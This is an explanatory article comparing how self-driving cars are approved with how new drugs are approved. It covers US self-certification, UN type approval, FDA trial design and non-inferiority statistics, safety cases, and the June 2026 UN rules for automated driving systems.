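# Approving self-driving cars: safety cases, crash statistics and the drug-trial model

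## How cars and medicines are allowed onto the market

Approval is the process by which public authorities decide whether a self-driving car may carry passengers on ordinary roads. By July 2026 the leading operators were selling hundreds of thousands of rides a week, according to Fischer (2026) in *Green Lights and Red Flags*, an overview for the law firm Holland & Knight. The United States has detailed federal rules for the brakes, lights and windscreens of these cars, but none for how well the software must drive. Since 2017 several authors have proposed filling that gap with a system like the one for new medicines, in which a company tests its product in stages and must convince a regulator before selling it.

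### What an automated driving system is

An automated driving system (ADS) is hardware and software that perform the whole task of driving, with no human supervising from the driver's seat. The task does not include choosing the destination. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, divides the task into four functions in its *Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020): sensing, perception, planning and control. If a cyclist is ahead, for example, cameras, radar or laser sensors detect a shape, perception software classifies it as a cyclist, planning software decides to slow down and leave room, and control software operates the brakes and steering.

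Driver assistance is different from an automated driving system (ADS), though the two can look the same to a passenger. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sets out the usual scale, from Level 0 (no automation) to Level 5 (full automation). At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. An ADS begins at Level 3, where the human may look away but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the system does not need a human to take over within the conditions it was designed for, and at Level 5 it can drive wherever a person could.

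SAE's levels describe roles, regardless of how well anyone performs them. A driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on still has the role of driver, and investigators take much the same view. In March 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American transport accidents, reported on two fatal crashes involving Level 2 systems and blamed drivers who had relied too heavily on the automation, according to Inside Global Tech (2026), a blog of the law firm Covington. When an ADS is driving at Level 4, there is no human driver to blame, and the car's safety depends on the software's driving decisions as well as the car's mechanics.

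Developers design every ADS now in service to drive only in certain conditions, including particular roads, speeds and weather. These conditions are the system's operational design domain. For example, one system may handle dry city streets below 30 miles per hour, and another may handle motorways in light rain. A claim that an ADS is safe therefore means little unless it specifies the conditions. NHTSA said in 2020 that an authority should assess a system built for speeds below 30 miles per hour at those speeds, and might also require a design that cannot drive itself any faster.

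### Three ways to let a risky product onto the market

American carmakers self-certify their vehicles. NHTSA writes the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS), which set minimum levels for aspects of performance such as stopping distance. The maker tests its own vehicle, declares that it meets every applicable standard, and can start selling it without an official approving the design. NHTSA later buys and tests some cars, and it can order a recall if a vehicle breaks a standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk to safety. If the maker contests the order, the government has to prove its case.

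Tesla's Cybercab was carrying passengers before the regulator had examined the evidence that it met safety standards. The car has no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla certified it as compliant with all applicable standards and began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026. NHTSA opened an audit the same day. According to the opening document, NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the audit would examine the process and technical data on which Tesla relied, including how far the company had simply concluded that certain standards did not apply to such a car. Tesla obtained an extension until 30 October to reply. By early December there was no further news of the audit and the service had spread to Dallas, according to a report on a Chinese technology site, IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉Cybercab合规路径将明确* (2026).

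Europe, Japan and the other parties to a 1958 United Nations agreement use type approval, under which a national authority must approve a car design before cars built to it can be sold. The carmaker submits the design, or "type", to the authority. A laboratory designated by the authority tests sample vehicles against the regulations, and the authority also checks that the factory can build cars that match the sample. If the design and factory pass, the carmaker receives an approval and may build any number of cars of that type. Other countries that apply the same regulation accept the approval without repeating the tests.

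Here the maker carries the burden of proof, and the regulator sees the evidence in advance. But the maker has to prove only that the sample passes the tests in the regulations, so the process may miss a danger for which nobody has written a test. For a long time the regulations barely covered driving itself, and the UN forum that writes them approved a global regulation for ADS only in June 2026.

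Medicines require premarket approval. An American company may not sell a new drug until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has judged the evidence that it is safe and effective for a stated use. The company must submit evidence before first giving the drug to human volunteers, and again before sale, after human trials that usually run in three phases. Under a 1938 law, a company could begin selling a drug sixty days after filing its safety evidence unless the FDA objected. In 1962, Congress required the FDA to approve each new drug explicitly and, for the first time, required proof that a drug works.

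The regimes differ most when the evidence is inconclusive. A drug then stays off the market even if nobody has shown that it is harmful, whereas an American car stays on the road until NHTSA can show that something is wrong with it. Inconclusive evidence is rare in type approval, because vehicles are tested against fixed limits such as a maximum stopping distance.

There is a decent reason to treat cars and drugs differently. An engineer can measure a car's stopping distance on a test track in an afternoon, and another engineer can repeat the measurement the next day. Researchers can't predict all of a drug's effects from its chemical formula, so they eventually have to give it to people and count the outcomes. Track tests suit conventional cars well enough, but it is much less clear whether they suit an ADS, because its most important quality is how it behaves among other road users.

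### A driver that no one examines

Britain and the United States developed their car regulations for vehicles with human drivers, and each gives responsibility for the vehicle and the driver to different bodies. In Britain, the Vehicle Certification Agency approves vehicle types, while the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency tests learner drivers. In the United States, NHTSA regulates vehicles, the states license drivers, and states and localities set and enforce the rules of the road.

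NHTSA and the driver-licensing offices could each rely on the other's work. NHTSA had to ask only whether a car would stop when someone pressed the brake pedal, not whether the driver would brake for a child. A licensing examiner could pass a learner after a short drive because anyone who manages the drive also has eyesight, a fear of injury and years of knowing what a child chasing a ball is likely to do. Software lacks that background, so half an hour of faultless driving is weak evidence of how it will handle a situation it has never encountered. Unlike one bad driver's failings, a fault in an automated driving system is also present in every car that runs the same version.

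Federal brake Standard No. 135, which dates from 1995, requires a foot pedal for the main brakes and a hand or foot control for the parking brake. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed to drop both requirements for vehicles without manual controls and to keep the stopping distances unchanged. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary, reports that NHTSA conceded it had not addressed whether the brakes are "actuated appropriately" in a particular situation on the road. The agency also took no position on how a passenger should be able to tell the car to stop. The amended standard would therefore ensure that the brakes work when the ADS applies them, but not that the ADS applies them at the right moment.

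NHTSA wrote its standards for windscreen wipers and defrosters on the assumption that a person needs a clear view through the glass, and in March 2026 it proposed to exempt cars that no person can drive. An ADS also needs a clear view, through its sensors, but the proposal contains no test for that. NHTSA (2026) notes instead that a failure to keep the sensors clear could be a safety defect. Makers now have to meet the visibility requirement before sale, but for an ADS the regulator would enforce it after something has gone wrong.

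These proposals are part of a wider revision of rules written for human drivers. NHTSA also wants to drop the requirement to display gear position in cars with no driver to read it, and to reword a rule that puts the tyre-information placard on the "driver's side", since these cars don't have one. By early December 2026 it had proposed changes to six standards, IT之家 reported, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, hoped to issue final rules soon. Until then the old requirements stand, and a maker whose car does not meet them needs an exemption. The amendments would make it easier to build a car without a steering wheel, but they would not add any requirements for how the car drives, so a car that runs red lights could still comply with the amended standards.

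American law makes it hard to write a federal standard for driving. Each federal standard must be objective, which the courts take to mean that compliance depends on measurements others can repeat. In its 2020 document, NHTSA considered an obstacle course for automated cars but doubted that it would be enough, since no course could come close to reproducing the variety of situations on real roads.

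The agency is also cautious because it once moved too early. It required trucks to stop, without locking their wheels, in much shorter distances than any truck then could, which in effect forced makers to fit antilock computers that were not ready. The devices proved unreliable, some trucks lost their brakes entirely, and a federal appeals court struck the requirements down. NHTSA has usually preferred to let a technology mature on the road before requiring it, which is almost the reverse of the order for drugs, where the evidence must come before the sale. When it proposed to require electronic stability control, which helps drivers keep control in a skid, 29 percent of model-year 2006 vehicles already had it, and NHTSA had real-world data on the crashes it prevented.

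In July 2026 NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million partnership with an SAE consortium to develop a driving standard, and it has since run pilot tests of junction scenarios with several ADS companies. NHTSA's earlier *ADS-Equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program* (2025) proposed a voluntary scheme for evaluating and overseeing ADS vehicles. The agency withdrew the proposal in June 2026, citing comments from industry that few companies would take part and from safety advocates that a voluntary scheme would not be comprehensive enough.

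In the meantime NHTSA examines the driving mainly through its power over defects. In May 2026, after reports of crashes, it opened an investigation of Avride, whose driverless technology was on the road in Texas. NHTSA wanted to establish whether the system could change lanes competently, respond to vehicles entering its lane, and react to a stationary object partly blocking the way. Learner drivers are tested on skills like these before they get a licence.

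The licensing authorities have noticed the problem too. In *Comments on Modernization of FMVSS No 135 To Accommodate ADS Equipped Vehicles* (2026), their association, the American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators, asked NHTSA to defer the brake change, preserve manual brakes for emergencies, and require strict credentials for anyone who controls a self-driving car remotely. The request for credentials fits the authorities' expertise, because remote operators are people and the authorities already know how to examine people.

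### Two ways to judge the driver

Regulators could examine a self-driving system in two main ways. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. The statistical-harm approach compares the system's measured rate of harm with a reference rate, usually an estimate for human drivers on similar roads. A regulator can ask for either or both, before or after deployment.

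The drug regime relies heavily on measured outcomes and combines several separate rules: a ban until approval, a burden of proof on the company, tests on gradually larger groups of people, statistical comparison with an alternative, and surveillance once the product is in use. A country could adopt some of these rules for cars without the rest. For example, it could ban driverless cars until they are approved but accept a safety case as evidence, or it could keep self-certification but require much better counting of crashes.

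## What a drug trial establishes and how regulators judge harm

Drug regulators let a company test a new drug on people only in stages, and the results of each stage determine whether the next may begin. By the end, the regulator usually has strong statistical evidence that the drug does what its label claims, but much weaker evidence of how often it harms people. This difference matters for self-driving cars because harm is the main thing their regulators want to measure.

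### From the laboratory to approval

Researchers first test a compound on cells and animals to learn whether it has the intended effect, which organs it damages and at what dose. They use the results to choose a first human dose well below the one that harmed the animals. The company then sends the FDA these results, a description of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the first human trial. The trial may begin thirty days later unless the FDA objects. An ethics committee and each volunteer must also agree. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), the FDA's first concern in every phase is the safety and rights of the participants. From Phase 2 onwards it also checks the scientific quality of the trial.

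In Phase 1, 20 to 100 people take the drug, most of them healthy. Doctors give a low dose to a small group, watch them, and raise the dose for the next group to find out how much people can tolerate and how the body processes the drug. Phase 2 enrolls 100 to 300 patients with the disease and lasts up to two years, according to RAPS's *Fundamentals of Pharmaceutical and Biologics Regulations*, a textbook for regulatory staff. Researchers look for signs that the drug works and settle on a dose.

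Phase 3, the main test, involves 300 to 3,000 patients over one to four years and usually compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. According to the FDA, most of the safety data come from this phase because earlier trials can miss less common side effects. About a third of drugs in Phase 2 advance to Phase 3, and 25 to 30 percent of those in Phase 3 advance further.

The company then submits everything, including the data on individual patients. FDA statisticians rerun the analyses, and inspectors visit trial sites and factories. For a new compound, the standard review takes about a year. An approval covers the use stated on the label, much as a claim about an ADS covers only its operational design domain. The limit is looser for drugs, because American doctors may prescribe them for other uses, whereas a developer can design a car not to drive in snow.

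### What each part of the design protects against

The U.S. Congress set the legal test for whether a drug works in *Public Law 87-781* (1962). A company must supply "substantial evidence", which the law defines as "adequate and well-controlled investigations, including clinical investigations". Qualified experts must be able to conclude from these investigations, "fairly and responsibly", that the drug will have the effect claimed on its label. The definition sets no minimum number of patients or level of statistical significance, so the FDA has had to decide what counts as adequate. It explains its current thinking in *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guide for companies.

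A trial needs a control group because many patients would get better even if the drug did nothing. Most colds clear up within a week without treatment, and people tend to join trials when their symptoms are at their worst and likely to ease. Patients in the control group take a placebo or the usual treatment over the same period, and researchers compare them with the patients who take the drug.

Randomisation means chance decides who goes into which group. If doctors decided, they might give the new drug to patients who seemed strong enough to cope with it, and who would probably have done better than the others even without it. Statisticians can adjust the results afterwards only for differences that somebody recorded, such as age or weight. Random assignment also balances unrecorded differences on average, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference chance alone is likely to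 leave.

Blinding keeps patients and doctors from knowing which treatment each patient is getting. It matters most when the outcome depends on effort or opinion. The FDA gives the example of a trial that measures how far patients can walk in six minutes. If the drug has a telltale side effect, patients who notice it may try harder, and the agency may conclude that the trial was not well controlled. Deaths are harder to influence this way, though a doctor who knew a patient was on placebo might still offer extra care.

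The trial plan names the main outcome and the method of analysis before anyone has seen the data, which stops the company from choosing a flattering result afterwards. A company that tested a useless drug on twenty unrelated outcomes, each with a 2.5 percent chance of a false success, would have a 40 percent chance of at least one success to advertise.

The FDA sometimes accepts a trial without a randomised control group, in which researchers compare treated patients with people outside the trial. It considers such comparisons prone to bias and trusts them only when the two populations are very similar, researchers define and record the outcome in the same way for both, and the effect is so large that bias is unlikely to explain all of it. A comparison of driverless cars with crash statistics for human drivers has the same structure, because nobody randomly assigns trips to one kind of driver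 or the other.

### One trial or two

The usual threshold of proof is a one-sided p-value of 0.025, which a drug with no effect would meet by chance in no more than one trial in forty. Two independent trials of such a drug would both meet it no more than once in 1,600 attempts.

The share of successful trials that are false positives also depends on how many of the tested drugs work. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drugs work, and a trial has a 90 percent chance of detecting one that does. If each drug gets one trial, about 22 ineffective drugs will succeed along with 90 effective ones, so a fifth of the successes are false. If the FDA requires a second successful trial, the false share drops below 1 percent, but nine more effective drugs are rejected. If half of the 1,000 drugs work, one trial each keeps the false share under 3 percent.

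For decades the FDA's stated norm was two trials, although since 1997 the law has allowed one trial plus "confirmatory evidence". The FDA's practice changed before its stated norm did. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) reviewed the new drugs approved from 2016 to 2024 and found that from 2017 the most common number of supporting studies was one. In 2020 more than half of the 49 new medicines reached the market on a single pivotal trial, according to the trade news site BioPharma Dive.

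In February 2026 two senior FDA officials declared this the default. Their paper, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval* (Prasad and Makary, 2026), listed the kinds of evidence that could support the single trial, such as knowledge of how the drug works, results from similar drugs, or data from routine care. The June draft words the policy more carefully. It says the FDA generally expects either a highly persuasive trial or strong confirmatory evidence. The FDA may also want a stricter threshold than 0.025 where there was little prior reason to think the drug would work, as in the example of the 1,000 drugs. It may accept a looser one for a grave disease with no good treatment. *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter, suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking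 for a second trial.

The policy is still a draft, and the FDA's leadership has changed since the article appeared. RAPS's *Diamantas backtracks on Makary’s policies issued in journal articles* reports that in July 2026 the agency's acting head said some policies Makary had announced in journals were not official. The examples were about cell therapies for cancer and treatments tailored to very rare genetic conditions, not the single-trial default.

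The FDA has also become more open to Bayesian statistics, in which researchers start with a probability based on what they already know, called a prior, and update it with the trial's data. For example, a company that has shown that a drug works in adults might use those results as the prior for a trial in children, and so recruit fewer children. However, a confident prior can outweigh disappointing new data. The FDA asks companies to justify the prior and fix it before the trial, according to *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), the agency's summary of its draft guidance from January. Ji (2026) adds in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* that companies should define success explicitly and work out beforehand, often by simulation, how the design would perform. In practice, that includes showing how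 often it would pass a drug that does not work.

### How the FDA weighs harm against benefit

Regulators judge harm differently from effectiveness. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists, as separate grounds for refusing a drug, failure to show that it is safe and too little information to tell. The company therefore carries the burden of proof for safety as well, but no general rule requires it to test a stated hypothesis about harm with a stated chance of error.

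That is partly because nobody knows beforehand which harm to look for. A trial has one or two main outcomes for benefit, while the safety tables may list hundreds of complaints, from headaches to liver failure. With so many comparisons, some complaints will be more common in one group by chance. Serious harms may occur too rarely for even a real difference to stand out. If a drug causes a fatal reaction in one patient in 10,000, and 3,000 people take it in trials, there is a 74 percent chance that none of them will have the reaction.

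For drugs taken for years to treat conditions that are not life-threatening, international guidelines call for about 1,500 people to have taken the drug before approval, only 100 of them for a full year. The FDA acknowledges in its June draft that a trial may be large enough to show that a drug works but too small or short to show that it is safe. Requiring only one trial by default could make this problem worse, because a second trial adds more people who might show side effects.

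Since every drug has side effects, the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks when patients use it as the label describes. Reviewers set out their reasoning in a standard table that covers how serious the disease is, how good the existing treatments are, what the new drug achieves, and what harm it does and how doctors could limit it. For each, they record the evidence, the uncertainties and their conclusion, but they do not calculate a score. A greater risk requires a larger and more certain benefit. Reviewers might accept a 1 percent risk of fatal infection in a drug that doubles survival in leukaemia, but they would reject a hay fever pill with a far smaller risk.

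Regulators approve most drugs based on a tested claim about benefit and a judgement about harm. In a few cases, regulators or companies have also tested the harm, and these cases are the closest precedents for a statistical test of a driverless car.

### Diabetes drugs and the heart

The FDA used to approve diabetes drugs because they lowered blood sugar, a surrogate endpoint for long-term damage from the disease. In 2007 Steven Nissen and Kathy Wolski pooled 42 trials of one of these drugs, rosiglitazone, and found that patients taking it had 43 percent higher odds of a heart attack. The uncertainty was large, with a plausible range from 3 to 98 percent. The drug lowered blood sugar, but it might have been causing heart attacks, one of the harms doctors hoped to prevent.

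The FDA responded in December 2008 by asking companies, in *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), to rule out a specified increase in cardiovascular risk. The measure was the risk ratio, the rate of events such as heart attacks and strokes on the new drug divided by the rate in the control group. Before approval, the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio had to be below 1.8. It had to be below 1.3 to support the conclusion that there was no unacceptable increase, as the FDA restated the rule for its advisers in 2018. A company whose drug had passed only the 1.8 test could sell the drug while completing a larger trial.

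The figures 1.8 and 1.3 are non-inferiority margins. The company must show that any increase in harm to the heart, compared with the control, is smaller than the margin. It does not have to show that its drug is better for the heart than the control or exactly as good, and no finite trial could prove the two exactly equal.

The number of events this takes follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a trial has two groups of equal size, that *d* events occur in total, and that the drug has no effect on the heart, so that about half the events fall in each group. Statisticians work with the natural logarithm of the ratio, because its errors are roughly symmetrical. Its standard error, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the truth, is

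√(1/(*d*/2) + 1/(*d*/2)) = 2/√*d*.

The upper end of the 95 percent interval lies 1.96 standard errors above the estimate, which leaves a 2.5 percent chance of error on that side. The drug passes if this upper end is below ln *M*, where *M* is the margin. The company also wants a 90 percent chance of passing if its drug is harmless, and in 90 percent of trials the estimate will be less than 1.28 standard errors above the truth. The margin must leave room for both:

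ln *M* = (1.96 + 1.28) × 2/√*d*, and so *d* = 4 × (1.96 + 1.28)² / (ln *M*)².

The numerator is about 42. For a margin of 1.8, ln *M* is 0.588 and the trial needs 122 events. For a margin of 1.3, ln *M* is 0.262 and the trial needs 611. A company must record five times as many heart attacks, strokes and deaths to meet the tighter margin.

Under the looser margin, a drug could still pass a trial with 122 events if about 68 occurred in the drug group and 54 in the control group, an observed increase of 26 percent. A drug that truly raised the risk by 30 percent would pass about 44 percent of the time, and one that raised it by 80 percent would pass only 2.5 percent of the time. With 611 events and a margin of 1.3, the observed increase could be no more than about 11 percent. If a drug truly cut the risk by a fifth, about 180 events would be enough to give it the same 90 percent chance of passing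 the tighter test.

The formula depends on the number of events, not the number of patients. If 2 percent of patients have an event each year, a trial needs about 30,000 patient-years to record 611 events, or 10,000 people for three years. Companies could reach that number sooner by recruiting people at higher risk, as the FDA had recommended. The trial of alogliptin, another diabetes drug, enrolled 5,380 patients who had recently had a heart attack or been hospitalized with unstable angina. It recorded 621 events, 305 on the drug and 316 on placebo, and the drug passed comfortably.

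Carelessness can help a drug pass a non-inferiority test. If many patients stop taking the drug, or if doctors fail to record some of the heart attacks in both groups, a real difference between the groups becomes harder to see. Such errors can make a dangerous drug look acceptable, whereas in an ordinary test of benefit they usually hurt the company. Regulators therefore need to look closely at how the company counted.

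Statistics also don't determine where the margin should be. If 20 in every 1,000 patients have an event each year, a ratio of 1.3 means six more patients per 1,000 would have one. Whether to accept that possible increase depends on what the drug does for blood sugar and what else patients could take.

None of the trials that followed found an increase in heart attacks or similar events, and some found a reduction, according to RAPS's *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*. Several drugs gained a new approved use as a result, and doctors now prescribe them partly to protect the heart. In October 2018 the FDA's outside advisers voted ten to nine to keep some requirement of this kind. The FDA (2020) nevertheless replaced the guidance in March 2020 with a draft that sets no fixed ratio for trials to rule out. In the draft, the FDA instead asks for broader experience with the drug,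 including at least 4,000 patient-years in Phase 3 trials, with minimum numbers of older patients and of people with heart or kidney disease.

It is hard to tell from this whether the 2008 rule succeeded. It produced a lot of knowledge about the drugs' benefits, which nobody had set out to find, but no sign of the harm it was meant to catch. Companies may have dropped riskier compounds before testing them, which the trial results would not show.

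### A vaccine trial sized for a rare harm

In 1998 the FDA licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea. In the trials before licensing, some infants had developed intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and blocks it. Untreated, it can kill. There were 5 cases among 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 among 4,633 in the control groups. The rate was about twice as high in the vaccinated infants, but if the vaccine did not cause the condition, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance 39 percent of the time. Within a year of the launch, the maker withdrew the vaccine after reports of cases accumulated. Later estimates put the risk at around one case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

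Merck was developing its own rotavirus vaccine, and after RotaShield it could not expect regulators or parents to accept another trial of 10,000 infants. It planned for at least 60,000 and eventually enrolled about 70,000, half of whom received a placebo. Fewer than 6,000 were enough to measure how well the vaccine prevented rotavirus illness, and nearly all the rest were enrolled to check for a single rare side effect.

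In the 42 days after any dose, six cases of intussusception occurred among the vaccinated infants and five among those given placebo. After allowing for repeated checks during the trial, the researchers could rule out a risk more than 6.4 times that of placebo. The plan required them to rule out a tenfold increase, so the vaccine passed.

For the period as a whole, this is weak reassurance, even from one of the largest vaccine trials ever run. An excess of one case per 10,000 would have meant only three or four extra cases among some 34,000 vaccinated infants. But RotaShield's cases had clustered in the two weeks after vaccination, mostly after the first dose, when the risk rose more than twentyfold. Merck's researchers therefore knew when to look, and they found no confirmed case in a vaccinated infant within 42 days of the first dose. Knowing when and how a harm occurs can partly make up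 for having too few participants. The trial could still have missed a smaller risk, which only surveillance after approval could find.

### When to stop a trial early

Large trials can run for years, so they appoint an independent monitoring board of doctors and statisticians to find out before the end whether the drug is killing people or saving them. The board sees the results for each group, while the company and the investigators remain blinded because the company has money at stake and doctors who knew the running totals might steer their patients towards the group that seemed to be doing better. The board can recommend that the trial continue, change or stop. As cases of intussusception occurred in the rotavirus trial, the board checked the balance between the groups against limits that Merck had set beforehand.

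Each time a board checks the data, a useless drug may look effective by chance. If the board checks five times at the ordinary threshold and stops as soon as the result looks good, the chance of a false success rises from 2.5 percent to about 7 percent. Boards avoid this by using stricter thresholds for the interim checks. A common scheme, which Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published in 1979, starts very strict and then relaxes. Its thresholds for five evenly spaced checks are as follows.

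| Share of planned events | One-sided p-value needed to stop for benefit |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.000003 |
| 40% | 0.0006 |
| 60% | 0.004 |
| 80% | 0.011 |
| 100% | 0.021 |

In a trial planned for 611 events, the first look would come after about 122. To stop for benefit then, the drug would have to appear to cut the risk by more than half, whereas a cut of about 15 percent would be enough at the end. Early results rest on few events and vary widely, so the most impressive ones tend to exaggerate the effect. Stopping also ends the comparison, because patients on placebo will want the drug, and the chance to learn about slower or rarer harms is largely lost. The strict early threshold has a practical advantage too, because it uses up so little of the permitted error that the final threshold stays close to the usual 0.025.

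Trial monitoring boards usually need less evidence to stop a trial for harm than for benefit. In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raised "good" cholesterol, in about 15,000 patients at high risk of heart disease. The trial's limit for harm was a two-sided p-value of 0.01 for deaths from any cause. In December the board counted 82 deaths among patients taking the drug and 51 in the control group, which crossed the limit. It recommended stopping, and Pfizer ended the trial and abandoned the drug.

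## What a safety case is and how it is used to approve self-driving cars

A safety case is a reasoned argument that a system is safe, based on knowledge of how it might fail. Engineers can foresee many of the ways an oil platform or a nuclear reactor might fail, and regulators in those industries often ask for a safety case before operations begin. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore platforms after explosions and fire on Piper Alpha killed 167 people in 1988. Drug regulators, by contrast, rely mainly on counting outcomes in patients.

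A safety case consists of claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the car stops for school buses". Evidence is anything that bears on the claim, including test results, calculations and crash data. The argument is the explanation of why the evidence is a good enough reason to believe the claim. It is the easiest part to leave out, because a thick file of test reports looks convincing without it.

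### One claim worked through

Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in Columbus, Ohio. The top claim in its safety case is that version 12 of its automated driving system poses no unreasonable risk to anyone on the city's streets, at speeds up to 45 miles per hour, in any weather except snow and ice. The company also has to define "unreasonable", usually by setting limits for different kinds of harm.

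No single test could settle a claim that broad, so the company's engineers list the hazards the car could meet or create and write a narrower claim about each. They argue that if all the narrower claims are true and the list leaves out nothing important, the top claim is true. It is very hard to prove that the list is complete.

One hazard is a child crossing the road beside a stopped school bus. Ohio law requires drivers in both directions to stop at least ten feet from the bus and wait until it starts moving or its driver signals them to proceed. Oncoming drivers need not stop on roads with four or more lanes. The engineers divide the claim that the ADS stops for school buses into four parts.

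| Claim | Evidence | A doubt to answer |
|---|---|---|
| The ADS recognises a bus with its red lights flashing from at least 64 metres away | Recordings of past encounters, which people have checked | Do the recordings cover every type of lamp? |
| It knows when Ohio law requires it to stop | Simulated approaches on roads with different numbers of lanes | Is the map of the lanes up to date? |
| It stops at least ten feet away | Track tests with a real bus at 25, 35 and 45 miles per hour | Was the track ever wet? |
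| It waits until it may lawfully proceed | Simulations and records from the road | Could a remote assistant wrongly tell it to go? |

The figure of 64 metres is for a car travelling at 45 miles per hour, or about 20 metres a second. If the ADS takes half a second to react and then brakes firmly, at 4 metres per second squared, the car travels 10 metres before it starts braking and 51 metres while it brakes. Ten feet of clearance adds another 3 metres.

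Suppose the company has recordings of 3,000 encounters with stopped buses, and the ADS recognised the lights in time in all of them. A system that missed one bus in 1,000 would still have a 5 percent chance of recognising the lights all 3,000 times. If the fleet met 200 stopped buses each school day, that system would miss about one a week. The company therefore needs evidence beyond the count. It might show that laser sensors can detect the bus's extended stop sign without the cameras, and that the car slows down for any stationary bus until it has confirmed that the lights are off.

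Then an engineer notices that all the recordings show buses with old filament lamps, and that the school district is switching to LEDs. Many LED lamps flicker hundreds of times a second, too fast for people to see, and a camera with a very short exposure can catch them while they are dark. The 3,000 recordings are still accurate, but they no longer support a claim about the buses now on the road.

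Safety engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. The company could answer it by recording encounters with the new buses, or avoid it by keeping its cars off the road while school buses are running, which would narrow the top claim. Until it does one or the other, it has not shown that its cars stop for school buses, and therefore has not shown that they pose no unreasonable risk in Columbus. Waymo, the largest American operator, recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars had passed stopped school buses.

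### The standards and the company behind the case

Three voluntary standards guide most of this work. ISO 26262, which dates from 2011, covers faults in a car's electronics, such as a computer that fails while the car is braking. Engineers rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how easily the driver could keep control. The worse the combined rating, the more rigorous the design and testing must be. Nobody can take control in a driverless car, so engineers have to assume the worst rating for control.

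The safety case that ISO 26262 already requires covers only faults. *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024), from MISRA, a British-based consortium that writes guidelines for vehicle software, sets out a broader structure. It treats personal transport as a service and covers a vehicle's development, manufacture, operation, maintenance and scrapping.

ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs when nothing has broken. For example, a camera can miss a flickering lamp while working as its maker intended, so a search for faults would not find the problem. Engineers who follow the standard look for conditions that could make a working system behave dangerously, such as low sun, unusual clothing or a lorry that hides half of a bus. They try to find as many as they can before the public encounters them.

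UL 4600, which the American standards body UL first published in 2020, covers the safety case as a whole but does not set a pass mark for driving. It lists many topics, and a company must either address each one or explain why it has not. It also requires an assessment by someone independent of the people who wrote the case, and it calls for measurements that would show whether a claim still holds once the cars are in service. In the Columbus example, the company could count how often a car first recognised a school bus from less than 64 metres away.

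A safety case also depends on the company that produces it. The LED problem came to light because an engineer noticed it and could raise it with someone with the power to act. A safety management system is the set of responsibilities and procedures that makes this more likely. It establishes who looks for hazards, who can stop a software release, how staff report problems, and how the company checks whether a change has invalidated earlier tests. Auditors can examine this through interviews and records. However, a careful company can still build a car that drives badly, so an audit cannot replace evidence about the car.

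### The United Nations rules of June 2026

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* has set the European Union's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022. On 24 June 2026 the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules, putting essentially the same requirements into two instruments because countries with different legal systems belong to different agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under the 1958 agreement on type approval, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also includes the United States, China and Canada.

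The rules apply to systems at Level 3 and above and are based on the safety case. In March, a Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group said the rules relied more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria. The remark appears in the session reports that accompany *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation.

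A manufacturer must first have a safety management system that covers development, production and use. According to Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which examined the draft, the manufacturer must also arrange periodic independent audits, both internal and external. It then tests the ADS in simulation, on tracks and on real roads. It must also show that its simulations are credible, for instance by comparing how a simulated car and a real one brake on the same wet surface. Authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests.

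The manufacturer brings the results together in a safety case. A type-approval authority reviews it under Regulation No. 185, while a designated assessor may review it under the global technical regulation (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Once the cars are in use, the manufacturer must monitor them and report significant safety events, and the cars must store data that investigators can retrieve.

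An ADS must be free from unreasonable safety risk and perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. Some of the detailed requirements sound absolute, such as one that Sidley quotes from the draft: "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". But the rules contain no numerical limit for crashes or injuries. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, told NHTSA that comparison with a hypothetical driver is not enough without objective criteria for measuring it.

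In September 2026, British officials pointed out that Regulation No. 185 does not specify how to assess some of its requirements, according to a list of UN documents on GlobalAutoRegs (2026). Two authorities could therefore reach different conclusions about the same safety case. Since countries applying the regulation recognise one another's approvals, a manufacturer would have a reason to apply to the more lenient authority. The UN working party has drafted guidance to make authorities' interpretations more consistent.

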